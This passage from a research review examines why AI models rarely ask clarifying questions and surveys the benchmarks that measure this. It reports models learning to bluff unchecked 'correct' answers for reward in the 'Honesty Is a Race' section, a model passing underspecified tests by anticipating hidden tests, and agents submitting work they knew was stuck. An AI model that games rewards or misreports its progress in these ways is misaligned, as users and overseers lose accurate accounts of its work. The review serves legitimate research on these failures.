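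Deleting this task makes the benchmark fairer and stops training from rewarding lucky guesses about the wording. But the model then never trains on a task where asking would have been right. On a clear task, a question still scores 0, which is reasonable because the model already has what it needs. If every training task is clear, a model that never asks gets the same reward as one that asks only when a task is unclear. Repairing the instruction, as Dan and colleagues did for most of the faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, has the same drawback.

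Filtering is also imperfect. OpenAI later audited hard SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that 59.4% still had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, and included the line "Hidden tests will check new behavior." The model probably learned about the parameter from Django's release notes in training, not from reinforcement learning. Still, the example shows how a model can pass an underspecified test by using prior knowledge of the author's choice, and a checker would reward that the same as working out the answer from the instruction.

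### What happens in training

The arithmetic shows which behavior a reward favors, but whether real models shift toward that behavior, and how far, has to be measured. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measurement. It split mathematics and coding problems into pieces and revealed them to a model one message at a time. In one version of the training, the model eventually received every piece and earned a reward only for a correct final answer.

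This made Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, better at the task. Its accuracy on problems that arrived in pieces rose from 58.8% to 64.3% of its accuracy on the same problems given whole. But when some of the pieces never arrived, the model recognised that it couldn't yet solve the problem in only 17.4% of cases, down from 23.0%. One would expect this from training only on solvable tasks. The drop is modest, comes from one small model, and concerns declining to answer, not asking. The figure rose to 68.4% when training included some unsolvable problems and gave credit for abstaining.

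Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested the mechanism in more detail, though not on ambiguous tasks. A model looks at a program and must say whether it is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm. It can also answer "correct", which the reward pays for without checking. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns $b$, while an honest attempt earns $r$ if the input works, which happens with probability $p$. In a group of $n$ answers of which $k$ are bluffs, the expected rewards relative to the group's average are

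$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}(pr - b)$$

Honesty should survive if $pr/b$ is above 1. The same formula covers the customer report if we replace the bluff with a question, which earns $b = 0$. If two of the ten attempts are questions and five of the eight reports pass, the first expression gives $0.8 \times (0 - 0.625) = -0.5$, as in the table. Since $b$ is 0, any chance of a lucky guess makes guessing better than asking.

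Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction in seven conditions, covering code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. They define collapse as 20% or fewer honest answers, and no run with $pr/b$ above 1 ended in collapse. Some runs below 1 also avoided it, because the model got better at finding valid evidence before bluffs had replaced its attempts. To check this explanation, they trained matching models with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, at the starting model's success rate. In nine matched pairs with $pr/b$ below 1, honesty collapsed in all nine models trained with the lottery and in four of the nine trained with the real checker.

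In single-turn training, the model practises only guessing, so it probably gets better at predicting what the tests require while its questions become rarer and don't improve. If questions disappear from the samples altogether, GRPO can't reinforce them, even if a later reward favours them. Bottman and Oblomkov avoided the corresponding problem in their logic puzzles by giving a large reward for honest answers at first and reducing it once the model had improved. Nobody seems to have tried the same schedule with clarifying questions.

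Too large a reward also made models worse at recognizing correct programs. At $pr/b = 3$, two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. The mathematics experiment had a similar result for "I don't know", which earned 0 while a wrong answer lost points. By the formula, abstaining should score better than answering once the penalty exceeds $p/(1-p)$, or about 2.3 for a model that was right 70% of the time. The model kept answering with a penalty of roughly 3, but with a penalty of roughly 9 it abstained on almost every problem, including many it could have solved. If set too high, a reward for asking questions could presumably make models ask too often.

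In the logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations before reinforcement learning. After honesty had collapsed, the classifier's scores still separated the two kinds of puzzle well, even though the model's output no longer indicated the difference. This is encouraging because a model that has stopped asking for clarification might likewise still represent a request as having two readings, though this experiment doesn't show that.

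### Before checkers were common

Concern about models that don't ask predates reasoning models. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 with people in conversations about emotional support, English lessons and donations to charity. At each point where the human expert had spoken, the model wrote its own reply to the same conversation. In the lessons, 3.77% of the teachers' messages asked for clarification, compared with 0.57% of the model's. In the emotional support conversations, the figures were 3.05% and zero.

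Shaikh and colleagues suspected preference training, so they trained the open model Mistral 7B with DPO and saved ten versions along the way. The longer the model trained, the less often its clarification requests came where a person had made one (a correlation of −0.78). There was no sign that it asked less overall. It asked for clarification in 0.47% of messages before DPO and 0.93% after, with margins of error nearly as large as the rates.

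The training data may explain this result. In UltraFeedback, the set of AI-generated preferences that Shaikh and colleagues used, 13.77% of the preferred answers contained a question of any kind, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. They think that people who judge a single reply tend to favour one that is immediately useful, and a question rarely is. This resembles the checker's effect, because in both cases the scoring stops before the answer to a question could improve anything. Labels based on later turns of the conversation, covered in a later section, are meant to correct this.

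Models can also fail to ask for reasons other than reinforcement learning. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) fine-tuned two small Qwen2.5 models, without a checker, to imitate example conversations that included clarifying questions. Afterwards, neither model asked any questions on a test about financial tables, whether the request was ambiguous or clear. Without fine-tuning, the larger model did ask when the prompt let it choose, but it asked on 41.0% of the clear requests and only 32.9% of the ambiguous ones, so it had little good judgment for a checker to destroy. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at higher reasoning effort, but they didn't compare versions of the model with different training, so their finding doesn't identify the cause.

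### When guessing is right

Guessing is sometimes reasonable. If the monthly report runs overnight and nobody will see a question until morning, a model that asks won't produce a report, while one that guesses the more likely reading has a 60% chance of being right. Single-turn training simulates this situation and teaches a sensible response to it. But a model that hasn't learned to recognize when a user is present may also guess when it should ask, even if the user could answer in ten seconds.

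Some apparent guesses are sound inferences from the project's files. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI gave its investigator agents access to each project's files so they could distinguish ambiguity that nearby code and conventions resolve from information that was truly missing. A checker that rewards the interpretation supported by the surrounding code teaches the model to read that code before asking a question.

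Even when nobody is there to answer, though, the model can leave a note. A user who reads the overnight report in the morning can then ask for the other version. If users reliably do so, and asking reduces the value by 0.1, a report with the note is worth 0.96 to them on average, compared with 0.6 for one without it. The checker gives both an expected reward of 0.6.

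## How well do models notice ambiguity in question answering?

A model must notice an ambiguity before it can ask about it or flag the interpretation it chose. Researchers have mostly tested this in question answering, where tasks are short and answers are easy to compare. The tests involve three separate skills: detecting that a question is ambiguous, asking a question that would resolve the ambiguity, and using the reply. A model could recognize that the request for a monthly report is unclear but ask which month the user wants instead of what "inactive" means. It could also ask the right question, learn that "inactive" means no purchase in 90 days, and then filter on the wrong column.

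### How the datasets are made

Many later datasets build on AmbigQA, which covers 14,042 Google questions. Min and colleagues had annotators search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to a question. They also rewrote the question for each answer, changing as little as possible, so that only that answer fitted. In the development and test sets, two people did this independently and a third reviewed their work. Each training question had one annotator and no review. A lower share of the training questions, 47%, had several answers, presumably because one person misses readings that another would find.

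AmbigQA can show whether a model finds the possible readings of a question, but it contains no clarifying questions. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) added them for 5,653 ambiguous questions to create a dataset called CAmbigNQ. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted each one by condensing AmbigQA's rewrites of the ambiguous question into a single multiple-choice question, and human editors then corrected 71.8% of the drafts. For "Who is Catch Me If You Can based on?", the clarifying question is whether the user means the 2002 film, the book or the musical.

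CAmbigNQ tests three skills separately. Its baseline models from 2023 scored 61.3 out of 100 for detecting ambiguity, 25.1 for writing the clarifying question and 40.5 for answering once the question's meaning was clear. The three scores measure different things, so they don't show which skill is hardest.

*CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) covers more kinds of problem, with about 12,000 items in eight categories. Some questions contain a pronoun that refers to nobody in particular ("When did he land on the moon?"), some leave out personal details ("Suggest me some gifts for my mother"), and some mention things that don't exist, such as a "Samsung Chromecast". Most of the material comes from older datasets, and five language experts checked the labels and the clarifying questions. The range is useful, but it makes a single overall accuracy figure hard to interpret. The Chromecast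 question mainly tests what the model knows about products, and a model could give decent gift ideas without asking anything.

*AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) contains 1,277 ambiguous questions to be answered from databases. For example, "What activities does each gym offer?" could be a request for the activities that all gyms have in common or for a separate list for each gym. Each reading corresponds to a different query in the database language SQL, and Saparina and Lapata generated databases in which these queries return different results. In the gym example, several gyms offer yoga, so the query for the first reading returns a result.

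This makes scoring simple because a program can run the model's queries and compare the results, but it also means that AMBROSIA tests whether a model can write out the readings, not whether it would ask about them. *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) still uses AMBROSIA, with a test set of 131 ambiguous and 309 unambiguous questions.

### Scoring one question

The Harry Potter question from AmbigQA shows how the scoring works. The reference has two entries. One adds "at the Odeon Leicester Square" to the question and gives the premiere date, and the other adds "in cinemas" and gives the release date. A model must produce its own list of rewritten questions $x_i$ with answers $y_i$. Each pair gets a correctness score

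$$c_i = \max_j \; \mathbb{1}[y_i \in \bar{Y}_j]\, f(x_i, \bar{x}_j)$$

Here $\bar{x}_j$ is a reference rewrite, $\bar{Y}_j$ is the set of accepted ways to write its answer, and $f$ measures how similar the model's rewrite is to the reference, from 0 to 1. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Precision is the sum of the $c_i$ divided by the number of pairs the model gave, and recall is the same sum divided by the number of pairs in the reference. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

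The simplest version sets $f$ to 1, so it scores only the answers. A model that gives only the cinema date has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. A model that gives both dates scores 1. A model that asks the user which date they mean scores 0, because its list of answers is empty. AmbigQA therefore treats a clarifying question the same way a single-turn checker does, although it rewards a model for covering both readings.

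A stricter version compares the words that each rewrite adds or removes. Suppose the model gives both dates and copies "in cinemas" exactly, but writes "at its premiere" for the other reading. Only "at" is among the five words the reference adds, so $f$ is 0.25 for that pair and the total F1 falls to 0.625. Most people would find "at its premiere" at least as clear as the name of a cinema in London. Low scores on this version can therefore come from different wording as well as from missed ambiguity.

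### Detecting ambiguity

Two years ago, models were barely better than chance at telling whether a question was ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues tested five models on a sample of questions from CLAMBER. The best, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. The smaller models called most questions ambiguous. On AMBROSIA, Saparina and Lapata told models that questions might be ambiguous and asked them to write a query for each reading. The best model, Llama 3 70B, found 31% of the readings of ambiguous questions, compared with 65% when each reading had its own clearly worded question. It found every reading for less than 2% of the ambiguous questions. For questions like the one about gyms, 83.5% of its correct queries used the separate-list reading.

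More recent models do better, but by less than their progress on other tasks might suggest. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) measured detection as the chance that a method scores an ambiguous question higher than a clear one, so 50% is again chance level. Claude Sonnet 4.5's own ratings of how ambiguous each question was reached 67% on AmbigQA and 58% on AMBROSIA. That model is more than a year old, and the strongest current models may well do better.

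Another method is to have the model answer a question several times and treat varied answers as a sign of ambiguity, but this can also flag clear questions, as Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*. A model asked for the capital of Georgia may answer Tbilisi or Atlanta, depending on whether it takes Georgia to be the country or the US state. A model asked where the Colosseum is may answer Rome, Italy or Europe, which are all true at once. Only the first question needs clarifying. Lee and colleagues therefore call a question ambiguous if it has two valid answers that cannot both hold under a single reading.

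What a model has learned also affects how much its answers vary. Nahum and colleagues point out that a model may answer a clear question differently when the wording changes slightly, which makes the question look ambiguous. An ambiguous question can also look clear, because a model that has learned only one reading gives the same answer every time. This is similar to the 30 coding attempts that all used the same reading of `is_following_end`.

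Nahum and colleagues' alternative uses clarifications of the question instead of answers. A model lists possible clarifications, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups. For "When did The Office end?", one group might concern the American series and another the British one. The best version averaged 63.3% across three datasets, while the best method that used answers averaged 60.9% and needed at least four times as much generated text. On AmbigQA, though, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better with answers (72.0% against 71.5%). Varied answers therefore carry some information about ambiguity, at least when the facts are short and the model knows them.

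Lee and colleagues built a detector, ARCHIVE, based on their own definition of ambiguity. A small classifier first picks out visibly broken queries such as "what is the". For the rest, a language model generates up to ten candidate answers, and a second model labels each pair of answers as agreeing, conflicting or neither. A classifier then uses these labels and the question to decide whether the question is ambiguous. They tested ARCHIVE on QuireQA, a set of 4,703 questions they labeled by the same definition. The table shows results for the factual questions with Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. Each column gives an F1 score out of 100 for identifying one kind of question.

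| Method | Ambiguous questions | Unambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 3.7 | 68.8 |
| Prompt that mentions ambiguity | 45.3 | 69.2 |
| Number of different answers | 49.7 | 0.0 |
| Entropy of answers | 49.7 | 2.4 |
| ARCHIVE | 61.3 | 85.7 |

The two methods that rely on varied answers labeled nearly every question ambiguous. About a third of these questions are ambiguous, so a detector that always says "ambiguous" would get the same score of 49.7. Part of the failure may come from where the methods set their thresholds, which don't affect Nahum and colleagues' measure. ARCHIVE also had an advantage over the other methods because Lee and colleagues trained it on QuireQA's labels. It seems to benefit more from learning QuireQA's definition of ambiguity than from comparing answers. On the full test set, which includes the broken queries, a version that used only the question's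 wording scored 87.6 and 85.5, not far below the full system's 89.1 and 89.9.

### Asking the right question and using the reply

A model can detect an ambiguity and still ask an unhelpful question about it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, people judged only about half of GPT-3.5 Turbo's clarifying questions helpful. Zhang and colleagues examined 400 unhelpful ones. When the user had left out a detail, such as a place or a date, about half of them asked about the wrong thing. When the wording was ambiguous, most were either too vague to answer or asked for something the user had already said.

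*Clarification Is Not Enough* (Su and Healey, 2026) studies what happens after a model asks a clarifying question. Su and Healey used PACIFIC, a set of conversations about company accounts. In one, the user asks for net sales from "cream and other", and the right response is to ask which year. They trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, to imitate such conversations. GPT-4o played the user and gave the missing detail only if the model's question had the same meaning as the reference question.

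| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Asked when the question was ambiguous, before training | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Asked when the question was ambiguous, after training | 68% | 71% |
| Correct final answer, if it asked | 28% | 18% |
| Correct final answer to a clear question, if it answered directly | 38% | 36% |

Imitation can therefore teach a small model when to ask, although it failed for the two Qwen models that Li, Wu and Meng fine-tuned. Su and Healey conclude that the main remaining problem is answering correctly after clarification, but the low final scores have at least three possible causes. If a model asks about the wrong detail, the simulated user replies only "irrelevant", and the model's wrong final answer still lowers its answering score. The models also got most of the clear questions wrong, so they had trouble reading the tables and doing the arithmetic even without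 ambiguity. Failure to use the reply would explain only the remaining errors. A test that gave every model the correct clarification, whatever it had asked, would separate these causes.

### Scoring a whole conversation

RegretBench, introduced by Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, combines the three skills in one score. Each item has a hidden intended reading. The model can ask up to five questions in its own words, and GPT-5 Nano plays the user. A program matches each question to one of the details that distinguish the readings, such as the country in "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?", or marks it as unsupported. The reward for a conversation is

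$$R = U - C - P$$

$U$ is 1 if the model ends up with the intended reading and 0 otherwise. $C$ is a cost for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model generates, and $P$ adds up penalties, for example for unsupported questions or for continuing to ask once the meaning is clear. *Regret* is how much less the model earns than a reference planner, a program that chooses among the same possible questions:

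$$\text{Regret} = R_{\text{planner}} - R_{\text{model}}$$

Gemini 3.1 Pro found the intended reading in 83.9% of conversations, with an average cost of 0.140 and an average penalty of 0.041. Its reward was therefore $0.839 - 0.140 - 0.041 \approx 0.659$ (the inputs are rounded). The planner earned about 0.998, which makes Gemini's regret about 0.340. Four of the models compare as follows:

| Model | Intended reading found | Questions asked | Cost | Penalty | Reward | Regret |
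|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.140 | 0.041 | 0.659 | 0.340 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.113 | 0.021 | 0.658 | 0.337 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning off | 75.4% | 1.16 | 0.103 | 0.026 | 0.624 | 0.372 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.219 | 0.137 | 0.439 | 0.557 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the intended reading about equally often, but Llama asked nearly twice as many questions and received over six times the penalty. A test that scored only the final answer would rate them about the same. K2-V2 asked almost no questions and found the intended reading only 39% of the time.

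Less cooperative users made the conversations longer. When the simulated user sometimes contradicted itself, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked 2.3 questions per conversation instead of 1.1, and its reward fell from 0.566 to 0.400. Llama 4 Maverick found the intended reading almost as often as before (76.9% instead of 77.5%), but its reward still fell from 0.565 to 0.490.

In practice, regret adds little information beyond the reward. The planner earns nearly the maximum of 1 on average, so a model's regret is close to 1 minus its reward. The cost also depends on how much the model writes, whereas the $c$ in the earlier calculations measured the burden on the user. Most importantly, every item in RegretBench is ambiguous, and Ta and colleagues kept only those whose ambiguity a reader could recognize from the question alone. A model that always began with one sensible question could therefore do well. RegretBench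 measures how efficiently a model resolves an ambiguity, but not whether it would ask needless questions when the user had been clear, or notice an ambiguity like the one in the Harry Potter question.

### What counts as ambiguous?

All of these scores depend on labels that people disagree about. When Lee and colleagues applied their definition to 1,679 questions from AmbigQA, they changed 206 from ambiguous to unambiguous and 15 the other way. By their counts, the 206 were about a third of the questions originally labeled ambiguous. One of these questions is about where the oldest bristlecone pine is. The original answers include a peak, a state and a country, but a single sentence can give all three without misleading anyone. Calling this question unambiguous counts as an error under AmbigQA's labels but not under QuireQA's.

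Other definitions conflict too. Nahum and colleagues regard "What is the tallest building in the world?" as ambiguous even if the same building is tallest by every measure, because a later question might depend on which measure the user meant. Lee and colleagues exclude such cases, as do Saparina and Lapata. The narrower definition seems better for deciding whether to ask a clarifying question right away, since the user gets the same answer whichever measure they meant. "How should I organize my desk?" is ambiguous in CLAMBER's scheme, because the user hasn't mentioned their preferences, but unambiguous in QuireQA's, because different suggestions can all be good.

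Agreement statistics need careful interpretation. In AmbigQA, the answers of two first-stage annotators matched with an F1 of only 60.8. Much of that gap probably comes from readings that one of them missed, because after the review stage the annotators and the authors matched with an F1 of 89.0 on a sample of 50 questions. For QuireQA, two people agreed on 88% of 150 questions, with a *kappa* of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But both people had co-written the paper, and 50 of the questions were broken queries like "what is the", which are easy to label.

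Kappa can also be misleading when nearly all items get the same label. In *MARCH* (2025), a dataset of ambiguous questions that take several steps to answer, five annotators had the same average agreement, 0.978, on whether items were ambiguous and on whether answers were informative. Yet kappa was 0.589 for ambiguity and 0.907 for informativeness.

More annotators wouldn't necessarily settle the matter. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which people judged whether one sentence followed from another. They still disagreed about many pairs when the researchers collected more judgments or gave people more context. The paper also cites work by Chen and Zhang that measures one person's uncertainty separately from disagreement between people. For the monthly report, one annotator may be certain that "inactive" means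 a closed account, and another equally certain that it means no purchase in 90 days. Both will say no if dataset builders ask them whether the request is ambiguous.

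## Do agents ask when the instructions leave something out?

Agent benchmarks largely avoid the problem of annotators who disagree, because their builders usually start with a complete task and remove information. The builders therefore know what they removed and can test the finished work to see whether it mattered. An agent can still score low either because it isn't inclined to ask or because it asks and then fails to use the answer.

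Suppose one agent asks what "inactive" means in half of its attempts at the customer report, and always gets the report right once it knows. Another agent asks every time but gets the report right only half the time. If guessing always fails, both succeed in 50% of attempts, although the first needs to ask more often and the second needs to get better at building the report. A benchmark that lets the agent decide whether to ask can't separate these two problems unless it also scores the questions. If the agent is told to ask, the benchmark mainly measures what it does with the answers.

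### Ambig-SWE: asking when told to

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AMBIG-SWE*, tested the two separately. They had GPT-4o write a shorter, vaguer version of each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out most of the code snippets and error messages. In the *full* condition, the agent gets the original issue. In the *hidden* condition, it gets the short version and can't ask questions. In the *interaction* condition, it gets the short version and can question a simulated user that has the original issue and knows which files need changing.

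For the main comparison, the interaction prompt required the agents to ask questions, because they otherwise mostly started work without asking. The comparison therefore tests how well they use the answers. All six models solved significantly more issues with interaction than without it, with relative gains of up to 74%, but fewer than when they had the full issue. With interaction, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-issue score, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

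These percentages are shares of the agent's score in the full condition, although one passage in the paper describes them as shares of the performance gap between the hidden and full conditions. For example, an agent that solves 30 issues in the hidden condition, 40 with interaction and 50 in the full condition reaches 80% of its full score but closes only half of the gap.

Getting more information from the user didn't reliably lead to more solved issues. Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 obtained almost the same amount, measured by comparing the agent's knowledge before and after the conversation, but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku 26.8%. Both reached a similar share of their own full scores, so Haiku is probably just weaker at programming. Qwen 3 Coder asked about six questions per issue, compared with four for Claude Sonnet 4, and obtained only slightly more information. When the user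 told Qwen which files to change, it still searched the code and found the same files again.

A separate experiment tested how readily agents ask questions. Each agent got either the full or the short version of an issue, with one of three prompts. The neutral prompt said the agent could ask if anything was unclear, the moderate prompt told it to make sure it had all the necessary information before proceeding, and the strong prompt described questions as critical to success. The table gives the percentage of issues on which each agent asked, first for short issues and then for full ones, so a perfect result would be 100 / 0.

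| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate prompt | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 / 8 | 58 / 10 | 82 / 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19 / 0 | 91 / 24 | 90 / 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 / 0 | 10 / 2 | 34 / 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69 / 30 | 17 / 8 | 6 / 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 / 46 | 91 / 95 | 94 / 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Qwen 3 Coder never asked when it had a choice, but it solved more issues when the prompt forced it to ask, which is the clearest reason to treat the two abilities separately. Llama, by contrast, asked about nearly every issue when encouraged to, including those whose descriptions were already complete. DeepSeek-V2 asked less the more the prompt encouraged it, for no obvious reason.

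Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that models almost never ask without explicit prompting. That seems too strong for Claude Sonnet 4, which asked questions on about 56% of the short issues when the prompt merely allowed them. The experiment also counted only questions in the first three turns, so it would have missed those from an agent that read the code first and asked later. On the other hand, the short issues left out more technical detail than unclear GitHub issues typically do, which should have made the gaps easier to notice. All six models are now well over a year old, so the figures are mostly of historical interest.

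### What newer agents do with the answers

*SWE-Clar* tests late-2026 models on much larger jobs. Its 100 tasks come from software commissions on the freelance platform Upwork, each of which paid at least $4,000 in total. The instructions require the agent to clarify critical details, such as how the client will run the software and what inputs it should accept, so the results don't show whether the agent would have asked on its own. The agent can ask any number of questions, but only before it starts programming.

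When the conversation ends, two runs of the agent continue separately from the same point. One writes the software and passes the task only if the software passes every acceptance test. The other answers about five questions per task on what the client wants, and another model grades the answers against a reference. The runs are kept separate because the questions could reveal requirements to the agent writing the software. For example, a question about which cancellations qualify for a refund implies that some don't.

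GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 67% of the tasks with a clarification score of 87.5 out of 100. Claude Opus 5 passed 63% and scored 84.0, and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 60% and scored 84.3. With a sample of 100 tasks, these differences are too small to rank the three models reliably. GLM-5.3 Flash passed the fewest tasks, at 39%.

To measure how much the questions helped, *SWE-Clar* also compares three conditions for two of the weaker models. The table gives the share of tasks passed.

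| Model | No contact with the client | Could ask the client | All requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking recovered 62% of the loss for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Unlike the Ambig-SWE percentages, these are shares of the loss itself. The last column shows that at least a quarter of the tasks failed even when nothing was missing, so some of GPT-6 Astra's failures are probably ordinary programming failures, though nobody tested it under the three conditions.

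Much of the remaining loss probably comes from details that the agents didn't ask about or only partly understood. The agents got only 2.8% to 6.4% of requirements outright wrong after the client had fully disclosed them, depending on the model. For 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements, the agent explained the requirement correctly but wrote code that failed the matching tests.

The original conversations between clients and freelancers offer some support for restricting agents to asking questions before the work starts. On average, 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. However, the timestamps don't show when the freelancers started programming, and some gaps are hard to see before programming starts.

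### HiL-Bench: gaps that appear during the work

*HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide whether to ask, and includes many gaps that the agent can find only by working on the task. Half of its 300 tasks are coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, and half are questions from BIRD, a benchmark in which the model writes SQL queries for a database. Human annotators planted three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in total. Of these, 42% are missing details, 36% are ambiguities and 22% are contradictions. One request concerns "overcrowded" schools, but neither the request nor the database defines overcrowding. Another is for patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric.

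The answers exist only in a registry that the agent can't read. The annotators also had to make each answer impossible to guess or find by searching, and ensure that filling one gap didn't reveal the answer to another. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if reference models passed it at most 5% of the time when they couldn't ask questions. At least one model also had to pass close to 90% of the time when given all the answers.

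The agent can ask questions through a tool called `ask_human`, which uses Llama 3.3 70B to compare each question with the registry. If the question targets one of the gaps, the agent receives the stored answer. Otherwise, it receives only "irrelevant question".

An agent may not realise that "overall rating" is ambiguous until it opens the database and finds seven columns with similar names. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the databases, the share of gaps it resolved by asking fell from 61% to 11%. Contradictions were the least affected, since they often appear in the request itself. An agent that asks all its questions before looking at the data will therefore miss most of what it needs to ask.

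### Ask-F1

HiL-Bench scores the questions as well as the finished work. Let $Q$ be the set of questions the agent asked and $Q_{\text{rel}}$ those that targeted a gap. Let $B$ be the set of gaps in the task and $B_{\text{addr}}$ those that the questions resolved. Then

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{|Q_{\text{rel}}|}{|Q|}, \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{|B_{\text{addr}}|}{|B|}$$

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{Precision} \times \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}}$$

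Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low. Suppose a task has five gaps. An agent that asks 50 questions, of which four are relevant and resolve four gaps, has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent that asks only two questions, each of which resolves a gap, has 100% precision, 40% recall and an Ask-F1 of 57%, but it still fails the task because three gaps remain.

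Ask-F1 reasonably measures both over-asking and under-asking, but it doesn't measure the value of the information an agent asks for. A question about a font and a question about which records to delete count the same if both are in the registry. A sensible question about something the annotators didn't plant counts as irrelevant. Every HiL-Bench task has at least three gaps, so the benchmark, unlike Ambig-SWE, doesn't test whether an agent refrains from asking when the instructions are complete.

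### What happens when the agent must decide

The figures below come from the paper's results table and differ slightly from those in its text. For example, the best pass rates with `ask_human` on the two kinds of task are 39.3% and 9.4% in the table, but 38% and 12% in the text. A task counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Passed, full information | Passed, could ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
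|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Coding tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
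| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Every model lost at least 51 percentage points when it had to decide what to ask. On the database tasks, GPT-5.4's questions were as precise as Claude's, but it resolved fewer than a quarter of the gaps. Gemini asked less precise questions than Claude but resolved nearly as many gaps. On the coding tasks, every model resolved less than 40% of the gaps. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about common programming practice that they fill a gap with the usual solution, even when the project needs something else.

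The pass rates make the agents' questioning look worse than it was, because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. If it resolved each gap independently with probability 0.61, it would resolve all four gaps in a typical task only 14% of the time. Recall is a better measure than the pass rate of how often agents ask for what they need. Claude's recall was fairly good on databases and poor on code.

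Ask-F1 doesn't predict the pass rate very closely, either. Claude had the lowest Ask-F1 on the coding tasks but passed the most. It asked many irrelevant questions, which lowered its precision but didn't stop it from finishing. Gemini's behavior may still be preferable when the user has little time.

Agents didn't always ask when they noticed a gap. Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed attempts by cause. In 45% of the Claude failures that the model classed as alignment problems, the agent acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. The GPT models more often acted on a wrong belief with no sign of doubt. Better detection of ambiguity might help them, but it wouldn't be enough for an agent that has already noticed something is missing. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask, which a later section covers.

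### Few questions, and often not the useful ones

Agents that operate a web browser for a user also rarely ask questions. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 74 tasks such as ordering food, booking a stay or comparing products. In four out of five runs, a simulated user with a detailed profile, such as a retired person on a low income, rewrote the instruction in their own words and could leave out anything that such a person wouldn't think to mention. The agent saw only the rewritten request, but it could ask up to five questions.

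The agents asked 609 questions over 3,330 runs, so at most 18% of runs included one. A fifth of the runs used the original instructions, which left less to ask about, but even if all the questions came from the other runs, fewer than a quarter of those would have included one. Only 24% of the questions were about a requirement the user had left out. The average share of requirements met fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the rewritten ones.

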